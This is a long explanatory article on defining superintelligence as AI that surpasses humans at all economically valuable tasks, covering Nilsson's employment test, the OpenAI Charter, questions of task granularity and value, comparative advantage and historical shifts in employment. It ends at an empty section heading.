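# Defining superintelligence by economically valuable tasks, and the objection that economic value changes over time

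## Where the economic definition comes from

Artificial superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans across a very wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually seen as the milestone before it, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of thing well. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) illustrate the difference in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* with two IBM systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not have worked on any other problem unless people reprogrammed much of it. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier in the US could have answered.

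Neither description specifies which tasks count. One way to specify them is to define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans at all economically valuable tasks. A definition that selects tasks by their economic value is an economic definition, and the tasks it selects are its task set. Which tasks are economically valuable depends on the date and the economy, so the task set keeps changing. A system could therefore start or stop counting as superintelligent without any change in the system itself, which is the AI researcher Julian Togelius's complaint.

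The economic wording did not start with superintelligence, though. It started with human-level AI, and with an attempt to replace the Turing test.

### Nilsson's employment test

A machine passes the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if it converses well enough for human judges to take it for a person. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a different test, the employment test, in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". AI programs pass it when they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress.

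The Foresight Institute's blog post *robo habilis* reproduces the central passage, in which Nilsson takes his examples from America's Job Bank, a listing of job classifications. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he says the list has more than 1,500 jobs and shows a sample of 22, including paralegals, geographers, dishwashers, roofer's helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. Manual and personal work therefore counted from the start, unlike in several later definitions of AGI. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered that humans do all of them, and wondered what else his colleagues thought "human-level" meant.

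In the summary of the article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson claims that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Using jobs as a test also requires the reverse claim, that machines able to do the paid work must have human-level intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) states the assumption behind this reverse claim, which is that humans are the generally intelligent system we care about, so an AI that makes humans obsolete in most practical matters should count as generally intelligent.

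A builder could try to pass Nilsson's test by writing a thousand special-purpose programs, one for each job. Nilsson argued against working that way and favoured general-purpose systems that can learn any job as a person does, but this was advice about how to do the research. The test itself covers "AI programs" in the plural, and its wording doesn't exclude a collection of special-purpose programs.

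*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that Nilsson adjusted his test partway through his article. The adjusted test is whether we have the capability to automate the jobs, even if no one does so. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. If a job vanishes before anyone automates it, a judge can still ask whether a machine could have done it. However, the adjustment doesn't settle which year's list of jobs the judge should use.

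MIRI then suggested testing machines by drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each (for lorry drivers, say, the written and driving exams for a US commercial licence), and scoring machines on all of them. MIRI conceded that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. A machine that passed them would have a wider range of job skills than any individual person, even if it were only average at each job, so "human-level" here begins to mean the level of a whole workforce.

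Researchers who used the term AGI adopted the idea anyway. After a 2009 workshop on a roadmap for the field, Adams and eleven colleagues chose Nilsson's goal because general intelligence varies so much among humans that they thought a fine-grained measuring system was practically impossible. A pragmatic high-level goal was the best they could agree on. The MIRI post also leaned toward the employment test, though its author expected to replace it within twenty years.

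### The OpenAI Charter

The best-known wording comes from the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 10 April, The Next Web had quoted the phrase for a general readership in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

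OpenAI does not credit Nilsson in the Charter, and may have chosen the same measure independently. Nilsson's machines had to do jobs acceptably, while OpenAI's have to outperform people. Nilsson also pointed to a list of jobs, whereas OpenAI refers to "work" without listing any and doesn't say whether "value" means a price or a benefit. The requirement that systems be "highly autonomous" is also new, and presumably excludes a tool that does brilliant work only while a person steers it.

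OpenAI's Charter uses this sentence to define AGI and contains no definition of superintelligence. The definition requires AGI to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, so AGI in OpenAI's sense could exist while people remained better at a good deal of that work.

OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because of a promise in the same Charter. If a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires some idea of what counts as success, and the economic definition is the only one in the Charter. AGI later became a term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft as well, where a good deal of money depended on it. In the later *Our principles* (Altman, 2026),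 OpenAI's chief executive repeats the mission without the economic definition and uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it.

Others have continued to use the economic definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the direction of human researchers, uses nearly the same wording: most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, says that "human-level" AI is commonly required to have the economically valuable skills of a human.

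Two related tests measure money more directly than the Charter does. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, discuss the Charter alongside the "Modern Turing Test" of Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which an AI passes by turning $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe the "Economic Turing Test" that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers. An AI agent passes for a given job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived.

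There is no consensus on the economic definition. Fletcher and Khan compare OpenAI's wording with Google DeepMind's, which refers to most cognitive tasks, and with a description from Microsoft that refers to all tasks. They treat such definitions as political instruments because each one directs partners, regulators and investors toward some capabilities and away from others. Even economists do not always use the economic wording. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a paper about output and wages, defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human levels.

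### From "most" to "all"

The economic definition of superintelligence takes the Charter's definition of AGI and changes "most" to "all". It is not common, at least in research papers, and may appear mainly in informal discussion. The closest definitions each differ from it. The economists Daniel Susskind and Pascual Restrepo use "all", but they are defining AGI. Newman applies economic wording to superintelligence, but only to a modest form of it, and writes "almost all".

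The difference in labels is understandable. An economist who wants to know whether production still needs human labour only needs to know whether machines can do every task at human level. Someone comparing such a machine with individual people would rank it above any of them, because no person is good at most jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes this distinction explicitly. Its standard is the abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not the combined skills of all of them, so it describes its subject as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI". AI that surpasses humans at all valuable tasks would exceed even the economy-level standard, so "superintelligence" seems a fair name for it.

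Replacing "most" with "all" also makes the definition much more sensitive to changes in which tasks are economically valuable. A few newly valuable tasks will rarely change whether a system qualifies under "most", but under "all" a single task that people still do better is enough to disqualify it.

Researchers who define superintelligence tend to draw on one of two definitions, neither of which mentions the economy. In the mid-1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes this definition but replaces "ultraintelligent" with "superintelligent". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually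 all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) treats this as the settled meaning, and rejects a rival terminology partly because it would corrupt "the Bostrom/Good definition". It also includes a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains, so "virtually all" allows some exceptions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives a stricter definition, which also doesn't mention economic value. It requires AI to far surpass human capabilities across all domains and to outperform even humanity's collective expertise.

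The economic definition is weaker than Good's and Bostrom's in some ways and stronger in others. Good and Bostrom require the AI to be better by a large margin ("far", "greatly"), while the economic definition only requires it to be better. The economic definition also excludes some of Good's "intellectual activities", such as a proof that nobody would pay for, at least if value means price. But it includes work that is mostly not intellectual, such as that of a roofer's helper or a dishwasher, so an AI with no body could perhaps satisfy Good's definition and still fail the economic one.

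### Why choose an economic test

The economic definition is attractive partly because researchers have a poor record of choosing tasks. MIRI recalls that Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, Good thought that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence very close. Machines have since surpassed the best human players, but this did not bring ultraintelligence very close. A long list of paid jobs is a much broader sample than one game and harder to rig. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares families of AGI definitions and finds that the decisive weakness of those based on general performance is that whoever claims a system is AGI also picks the tasks. America's Job Bank existed for employers and job seekers,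 who had no stake in how an AI system was judged.

An economic test also avoids the dispute over whether a machine can really think. *Beyond the Turing Test* instead treats the key question about AI as whether it can "hold down a job", which an employer can judge without any theory of mind. Any definition based on performance shares this advantage. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom and notes that his definition is also noncommittal about how a superintelligence works inside and about qualia (felt experience).

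Another reason to use an economic definition is that economic activity is observable. Employers keep payrolls and firms record sales. Sarma and colleagues choose their definition of AGI partly for its emphasis on measurable task performance. Aguilera Briones agrees that the economic criterion is measurable in principle but calls the measurement enormous and contested. Payrolls and sales records show adoption rather than capability. A firm may keep its staff because of regulation or habit when a machine could do the work, so payrolls can understate what AI can do. If the judge looks at capability instead, as Nilsson does, payrolls are of little help and someone has to write and mark exams.

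The best argument for the economic test is probably that it tracks something people care about. Foresight Institute quotes the economist Robin Hanson on machines that do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on, and so earn almost all income. Anyone worried about that future wants to know when AI will be able to do the paid work, and an abstract intelligence score is of little use to them. Aguilera Briones regards this link to a measurable social consequence as the strongest defence of economic definitions, but objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace workers without matching their abilities because it is cheap and easy to copy, and another can match human abilities in a field where nobody is hiring. On this view, a market-based definition may suit a forecast about jobs, but anyone who offers it as a measure of cognition needs to justify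 doing so.

Some critics also question whose values the market reflects. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) report that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed the "Levels of AGI" scheme in 2023, rejected definitions based on economic value alone because people also value things that are harder to quantify. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and argue that the Charter's wording reduces complex scientific and social questions to economic metrics. That is a fair objection to making the Charter's AGI the goal of a whole research field, but it has less force against someone who only wants to know when AI will reach a certain economic threshold.

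Even that more modest user needs to know which economy the threshold refers to. Aguilera Briones gives the Charter definition only partial credit for stability over time. The mix of occupations changes slowly, which helps, but OpenAI never set a rule for reinterpreting the baseline as it changes.

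## What counts as a task, as value and as surpassing humans

The economic definition of superintelligence fits on one line:

For every task *t* in *T*: *A*(*t*) > *H*(*t*)

Here *T* is the task set, *A*(*t*) is how well the AI does task *t*, and *H*(*t*) is how well the comparison group does it. The comparison group is the humans the AI must surpass, with any tools they may use. Applying the formula requires deciding what counts as one task, what makes a task economically valuable, who belongs to the comparison group, and whether "better" includes "cheaper".

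The Charter's definition of AGI doesn't specify whether "most" work means most tasks, most working hours or most wages. A definition that covers "all" work doesn't need to choose between these measures.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns a similar comparison into a statistical test. The evaluator sorts tasks into families and, for each family, subtracts the human experts' average score from the AI's. The evaluator then divides this difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference could vary by chance. The AI surpasses the experts in a family if the result reaches a threshold such as 2. To count as superintelligent, the AI must surpass the experts in every family and meet further conditions, such as sustained self-improvement.

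This test shows whether the AI is better, but not whether it is much better. Suppose the AI beats the experts by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. With 25 tasks in the family, the standard error is 2, so the AI scores 0.5 and fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, so the AI scores 2 and passes with the same 1-point lead. The test suits the economic definition, which only requires the AI to be better. But the AI can lose to the experts on several tasks and still win on the family average, so winning in every family is a weaker condition than winning at every task.

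### How finely to divide the work

Dividing jobs into finer tasks usually makes the definition harder to meet. If each whole job counts as one task, an AI can make up for weakness in one part of the job with strength in another. An AI paralegal that researches case law far better than any human but is slightly worse at calming an anxious client would probably be the better paralegal overall. If research and client care count as separate tasks, though, the AI fails at client care and so doesn't meet a definition that requires surpassing humans at all economically valuable tasks.

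A list of small tasks can also make the definition easier to meet, because it may leave out the work of fitting them together, such as noticing that two results conflict. An AI could outperform humans at every task on the list and still do the whole job badly.

Experts' forecasts seem to depend a great deal on whether the unit is tasks or jobs. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median estimate for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, while full automation of labour doesn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. If jobs were only bundles of tasks, the two events should come at about the same time. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect how people respond to the wording of the questions, but that is also a reason for a definition to state its unit.

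Economists often divide work into very small tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models "atomistic" tasks that are gross complements, meaning producers need all of them and cannot easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Small units make sense in this model because a single task that machines cannot do may hold back total output.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark built from real work, uses both levels. OpenAI started with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 high-earning occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. It took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and had a language model label every task as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Up to 40% of the weighted work in a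 "digital" occupation may therefore be work that no computer program can do by itself.

*GDPval* covers only predominantly digital occupations, and *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch because it concerns the mind rather than the sensors and limbs attached to it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the "Levels of AGI" scheme for excluding physical tasks without giving a reason. They point out that physical tasks look no harder to test than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed testing whether a machine could enter an average American home and make coffee.

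The economic definition includes manual work unless it is reworded to "all economically valuable cognitive tasks". Including manual work makes superintelligence depend partly on robotics, which is odd for a term about intelligence. An AI could outperform every scientist alive and still not qualify because it lacked good robot hands.

### Which humans, and at what cost

"Surpasses humans" could mean surpassing the median adult, the typical worker in the job, the best specialist in the world or a large organisation. The median adult cannot fly an airliner or remove an appendix, so beating them at these tasks means very little. The phrase "economically valuable tasks" suggests a comparison with people who hold the job, but it doesn't specify how skilled they are.

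*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools perform better, and could in principle build a superintelligence to do the task for them.

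An AI that matches individual experts across a broad range of tasks falls between these two definitions, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. Whether it meets the economic definition depends on the comparison group. It would surpass the typical worker in every occupation it covers, but it would only equal the expert and would presumably perform worse than a large firm.

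They also consider a stricter standard, "human obsolescence", which an AI meets once it does as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. They decide against it partly because people would still have to direct the AI toward results that people find worthwhile.

Definitions also differ on whether machines must cost less than humans. The surveys that Aguilera Briones cites require machines to work "better and more cheaply", while the Charter only requires them to "outperform" humans. A machine that folds laundry perfectly for $100 an hour outperforms a cleaner in one sense, but no hotel would buy it, because a cleaner costs less. Anyone predicting what will happen to jobs therefore needs the cost condition.

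If the definition includes a cost condition, however, whether an AI qualifies depends on computing prices and wages as well as on the AI itself. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. An AI that fails the cost condition today could therefore meet it in six years without any gain in ability. It seems better to leave cost out of the definition of superintelligence and treat "cheaper than humans" as a separate milestone.

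### Three meanings of "economically valuable"

A task can be economically valuable in three senses: somebody pays a human to do it, its output has a market price, or people benefit from having it done. Much ordinary work is valuable in all three senses. A baker earns a wage, customers pay for the bread, and people benefit from eating it.

Work can earn a wage, have a market price or provide a benefit without doing all three. A city pays police officers to patrol its streets but doesn't sell the patrols, so the work has a wage and a benefit but no market price. A weather app can sell forecasts that software produces with hardly any human labour. A man who cares for his elderly mother at home provides a large benefit but earns no wage and sells nothing.

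Someone can also earn money for work that does little good. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes creating value from capturing it. A firm can earn revenue by exploiting its market power or by leaving others to bear the harm it causes. Its employees' tasks would count as economically valuable in the first two senses but perhaps not in the third.

The price of a thing can differ greatly from how much people benefit from it. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that nothing is more useful than water, but it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. In his terms, water has high use value (how much people benefit from having it) and low exchange value (what it sells for).

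The later explanation is that price depends on how much the buyer values the last unit sold, while total benefit includes the value of every unit. Suppose a household would pay $1,000 for its first litre of water each day, $10 for the tenth and one cent for the 500th. If 500 litres are available, the price is about one cent a litre, because sellers cannot charge more for one litre than for another. The household pays about $5 a day for water that is worth well over $1,000 to it. Diamonds are expensive because they are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to a buyer who will pay a lot.

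The same is true of tasks. If plenty of people can teach children to read, reading lessons will be cheap however much good they do. For the same reason, a task's price can collapse after automation even though people benefit from it as much as before. The task would then still count under a definition based on use value, but not under one based on exchange value.

In *LifeVal*, another OpenAI benchmark, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate part of the value that lies outside paid work. They surveyed 3,837 people, recruited to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, and asked them to imagine a perfect digital assistant that could give advice and do things on a computer but could not do physical work. Each person saw a random 30 categories of everyday activity, such as managing money or finding childcare, and gave the most they would have paid for help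 with each one during 2025. Across 148 categories, the answers implied a total of about $1.7 trillion a year for the whole country.

Yang and colleagues used a survey because many of these tasks have no comparable market wage. Time spent is also a poor measure of their value, since choosing health insurance takes an afternoon but can matter for years. The total value is more than half of what the workers in *GDPval*'s 44 occupations earn, so a definition that counts only paid work may leave out much of the value.

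The figure is open to some doubt, however. It works out at more than $6,000 a year for every adult in the US, and people priced each category separately, so they might offer much less if they saw the total. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers depend on how the survey framed the question and on what people imagine such an assistant could do. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a rich person's minor inconvenience can count for more than a poor person's serious need. Even so, the survey shows that researchers can put numbers on the third sense of value, though much rougher ones than wages or prices.

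### Whether the definition slights unpaid work

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the Charter's criterion "assumes that other types of work are less valuable", a point they credit to the "Levels of AGI" researchers. They don't name these other types, but unpaid work is the obvious case. If AGI means outperforming humans at paid work, then raising a child or looking after a sick neighbour seems to rank below writing advertisements. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* makes a similar point about care, friendship and parenting, which can be deeply valuable even though nobody pays for them.

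One reply is that selecting tasks for a purpose doesn't rank their worth. A labour economist who wants to know when wages will fall has to study paid work, and leaving parenting out of that forecast doesn't insult parents. Aguilera Briones supports part of this reply by listing different purposes a definition can serve. A definition meant for forecasting should track measurable trends, and it can do that even if it isn't suitable as a public standard.

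The reply is less convincing as a defence of OpenAI, which uses the definition to state its mission and so implies that such a system is worth building. In their later paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use economic definitions of AGI as an example of a "goal lottery", where incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt goals without good scientific or social reasons.

The objection also applies only to the first two senses of value. If "economically valuable" means that people benefit, the task set already includes caring for a parent. Anyone who chooses this sense avoids the objection but has to rely on evidence like the *LifeVal* survey.

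### Tasks that require a human

For some tasks, part of what the buyer wants is for a human to do them. People buy concert tickets to see a particular person play, though they could hear a flawless recording at home for almost nothing. They still follow human chess tournaments decades after machines became unbeatable. Jurors usually receive a small fee, and a defendant with the right to a jury is entitled to be judged by other people, however accurate a machine's verdict is.

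One such task *t* is "a human violinist performs live". An AI cannot do this at all, so *A*(*t*) never exceeds *H*(*t*). A few tasks like this make no difference if the economic definition requires AI to surpass humans at "most" tasks. But if it requires "all" tasks and is taken literally, a single one means that no AI could ever be superintelligent, whatever else it could do.

This problem is worse if value includes unpaid activity. Yang and colleagues remark that an AI can advise you about sleeping and eating but cannot sleep or eat for you. People benefit enormously from both, and no one else can do either for them.

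One solution is to describe tasks only by their output, but this can change the task. A concert violinist's task would become "fill a concert hall with violin music", which a machine could do better than any violinist. But audiences buy tickets to watch a violinist play. If they won't pay to watch a loudspeaker, the new task may have little economic value, and surpassing humans at it would count for little toward superintelligence.

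The other option is to exempt tasks where people want a human, as some surveys of AI experts do, but then somebody has to decide which tasks are exempt. Violinists and jurors are easy cases, but patients may also want a human nurse, and many parents want a human teacher. If nursing and teaching are exempt, an AI could count as superintelligent while millions of people still held jobs that the definition excluded. The definition would lose much of its connection to the labour market, which was the best reason for using it.

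If the definition exempts tasks that buyers want humans to do, then the more people dislike dealing with machines, the fewer tasks an AI has to do to qualify. A distrusted AI could therefore qualify with less ability than a popular one would need.

A narrower exemption would cover only preferences that vanish when buyers don't know who did the work. Suppose listeners hear two unlabelled recordings, one by a human and one by an AI. If they prefer the human's, the AI's recording is worse and the exemption doesn't apply. If they prefer the AI's but change their minds when they learn an AI made it, they care about the performer rather than the sound. Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test is similar, since the AI has to get hired without revealing that it is an AI.

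Nobody can run a blind test of this kind on a jury or a live concert, so someone would still have to judge which tasks to exempt. But the test would stop people from exempting nursing or teaching merely because today's machines are bad at them. The resulting definition would be longer but workable, with "all" meaning "all except those where people value having a human worker for its own sake".

### Comparative advantage

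Even if an AI surpassed humans at every task, employers might still pay humans to do some of them. Economists have known this since the early nineteenth century from the principle of comparative advantage, which says that who does a task depends on how much other output each worker gives up by doing it.

Take one AI system and one person, who can each either make engineering drawings or answer customers' phone calls.

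| | Drawings per hour | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 120 | 12 |
| Person | 1 | 6 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but its lead is much smaller on the phone because callers talk no faster to a machine. In the time it takes to answer one call, the AI could finish 10 drawings, while the person could finish only one sixth of a drawing.

Now suppose that each has ten hours and there are 60 calls to answer. If the AI takes the calls, it spends five hours on them and makes 600 drawings in the other five, while the person makes 10, for a total of 610. If the person takes all the calls, the AI draws for all ten hours and makes 1,200. Having the weaker worker answer the calls therefore yields 590 more drawings.

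The AI's owner would therefore gain by paying the person anything up to the value of 10 drawings per call. The person would accept anything above the value of one sixth of a drawing, which is what they could otherwise produce in that time. At six calls an hour, the hourly wage would be worth between 1 and 60 drawings.

The wage may be well below the top of that range, and it may be too low to live on. The example works because the AI's hours are scarce. The person needs an hour to handle the calls that the AI handles in 30 minutes, so no employer will pay the person more than half the AI's hourly cost. If the AI costs $40 an hour, the wage can reach $20. If that cost falls by a factor of four each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for computing, the maximum wage drops to $5 after one year and $1.25 after two.

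The definition is based on performance, so the fact that people have jobs is not evidence against superintelligence. An AI could surpass them at everything they do and still leave them employed, because employers compare costs.

Requiring the AI to be cheaper creates another problem. In a competitive market, employers keep giving people the tasks that people do more cheaply. As long as workers will accept a low enough wage, the AI will not be cheaper at every task, so it will fail a definition that requires it to do everything "better and more cheaply". It could meet that definition only once wages could fall no further, either because the law sets a minimum or because people would rather not work for so little.

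### A model in which superintelligence is useless to humans

Comparative advantage suggests that humans and far more capable machines would trade with each other. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite result in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their model, each agent is a human or an AI that both buys and sells. Every round, each agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on everyone else's, and the total amount of money stays constant. Agents choose these shares to maximize their long-run average benefit per round. The model is in equilibrium when no agent can do better by changing only its own shares.

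With two agents, A and B, let *p* be the share of its money that A spends on B's products and *q* the share that B spends on A's. In the long run, A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar it spends on its own products and *b* from each dollar it spends on B's, its average benefit per round is

*q* / (*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Buying from B can raise the second factor, but it always lowers the first, because the money goes to B. The case most favourable to trade is when B spends everything on A and *q* = 1. If A then buys nothing from B, A ends up with all the money and gets *a*. If A spends everything on B, each of them holds half the money and A gets *b*/2. Buying from B is therefore worth it only if *b* is at least twice *a*. The same applies to B, so there is no trade in equilibrium unless each agent at least doubles its benefit per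 dollar by buying from the other. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to buy.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two humans, and assume that any buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they would do better spending the money on themselves. Any dollar a human spends on an AI therefore never returns to the humans. A human who kept buying would eventually have no money and no benefit, so in every equilibrium the humans trade only with each other, and the AIs are worth nothing to them.

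This conflicts with the drawings and phone calls because Cai and colleagues' model uses a single number for how good each seller is to each buyer. There is only one product, so humans can't have a comparative advantage, and a human seller can't win customers by cutting prices. Cai and colleagues list different products as future work, along with a growing money supply and agents who care more about the near future than the distant one. The last of these matters a lot because, in this model, a person who bought excellent medical care from an AI for forty years and then ran out of money would count as having gained nothing. The AIs in the model also keep whatever they earn, whereas today they have owners who spend it.

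The model is therefore weak as a forecast, but it does raise the question of who has to find a task valuable for it to count. If two AIs traded only with each other, their products would have prices and buyers, but no human would benefit. The phrase "economically valuable" doesn't settle whether such tasks belong in the task set. The simplest answer is to count only tasks that humans pay for or benefit from, but the definition would need to include that condition.

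### How the Charter scores

Aguilera Briones assessed the Charter's definition of AGI for many of these gaps using DAF-AGI, a framework for rating how well a definition would let independent judges decide in public whether a system qualifies. Each of the framework's five criteria is scored high, partial or low, and the Charter's definition scores partial on all five.

| Criterion | Why the Charter scores only "partial" |
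|---|---|
| Can competent judges agree on a result? | They could measure the work in principle, but the Charter doesn't say where one occupation ends and another begins, or whether machines must actually be doing the work or merely be able to. |
| Does it require breadth? | It does, but whoever applies the definition selects the occupations. |
| Is it explicit about autonomy? | It requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no condition that a judge could check. |
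| Is the comparison with humans precise? | It implies a human worker in an occupation, but not how skilled a worker, or at what cost and quality. |
| Does it keep its meaning over time? | Broadly yes, but there is no record of how to reinterpret the mix of occupations as it changes. |

Changing "most" to "all" would fill few of these gaps. Judges would no longer need to weigh occupations against each other, but they would still have to choose the occupations and the workers.

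Other definitions score better than the Charter on some criteria. Aguilera Briones gives *A Definition of AGI* a high score on three, partly because it names well-educated adults as its comparison group and fixes ten areas of ability in advance. The bare claim that AI beats humans at most cognitive tasks does worse than the Charter, with a low score on four criteria. No definition scores high on every criterion. Aguilera Briones assigned all the scores alone and says that independent raters still need to check them, so small differences may not mean much.

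Aguilera Briones also looks at who controls each definition, but doesn't score this. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally. Saying that AGI has arrived helps OpenAI raise money, but the company also has contractual and regulatory reasons to say that it hasn't. The Charter appoints nobody to certify the result, and an outsider who disagreed would have nowhere to appeal.

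## Why a task's economic value changes over time

The economic value of tasks changes as existing tasks come to make up a larger or smaller share of the economy, new tasks appear, and old ones disappear. Farming is a clear example of a shrinking share, because people need food as much as ever but very few now work at producing it.

### The decline of farm work

In 1860 more than half of the US labour force worked on farms, according to the National Academies' *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995). In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*, farmers made up 15.6% of US employment in 1910 and farm labourers 17.4%, or 33% together. By 2000 each group made up 0.6%. A different series, in strategy+business' *US Farms Still Feed the World But Farm Jobs Dwindle*, puts agriculture at 41% of the labour force in 1900,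 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. The levels differ, presumably because the two series count different people, but the share fell by about 95% in both.

Total US farmland grew over the twentieth century. Figures from the USDA Economic Research Service show 5.7 million farms averaging 146 acres in 1900 and 2.1 million averaging 441 acres a century later, which imply an increase from about 830 million acres to 930 million. Ploughing, sowing and harvesting remained economically valuable tasks throughout, but far fewer people did them. A machine that could do all farm work and nothing else could have done a third of American jobs in 1910 and about one in eighty in 2000.

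Employment shifted to other occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, professional and technical workers grew from 4.4% of employment in 1910 to 23.3% in 2000, and clerical workers from 5.2% to 17.4%. Much of this growth was in jobs that already existed in 1910, such as doctor and clerk, but some of the jobs were new.

### How new tasks appear

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of today's work is new since 1940. They note that economists had mostly treated the set of tasks as fixed, an assumption that implies automation pushes people into an ever narrower range of activities.

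Their method relies on how the US Census Bureau classifies jobs. People describe their jobs to the Census in their own words, and coders match each description to one of about 35,000 occupation titles in an index. When coders keep meeting a job that fits no title, they report it to managers, who add a new title if the job is distinct and common enough. Autor and colleagues compared each decade's index with the one before, using software to match similar titles, and then removed by hand any remaining titles that only reworded old ones. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" as new because the index already had "Software developer".

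The remaining titles include "Airplane designer" (1950), "Mental-health counselor" (1970), "Artificial intelligence specialist" (2000) and "Technician, wind turbine" (2010). Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles added to the index after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The 60% is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. If 30 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 30% of its workers hold new titles. They tested this assumption on the complete 1940 records, which do include people's own descriptions of their jobs. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers holding them, but the share of workers rose less than one for one with the share of titles, so the true figure may be lower than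 60%.

A new job title also doesn't always mean a new kind of task. "Sommelier" entered the index only in 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. Autor and colleagues say that new work often involves new expertise within an existing activity, such as electrical work on solar panels, or a niche service that has found a bigger market, such as nail care. Wholly new activities are rarer. One of their examples is the Wright brothers, who each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910.

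To find out where new titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as "augmentation" if it resembled what an occupation produces and as "automation" if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. A patent could be both. New titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. Demand also affected how quickly new titles appeared. Competition from Chinese imports slowed them in the occupations it affected, and changes in the population's age structure sped them up in others. A task can therefore become valuable because customers change, without any new technology.

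### How tasks disappear

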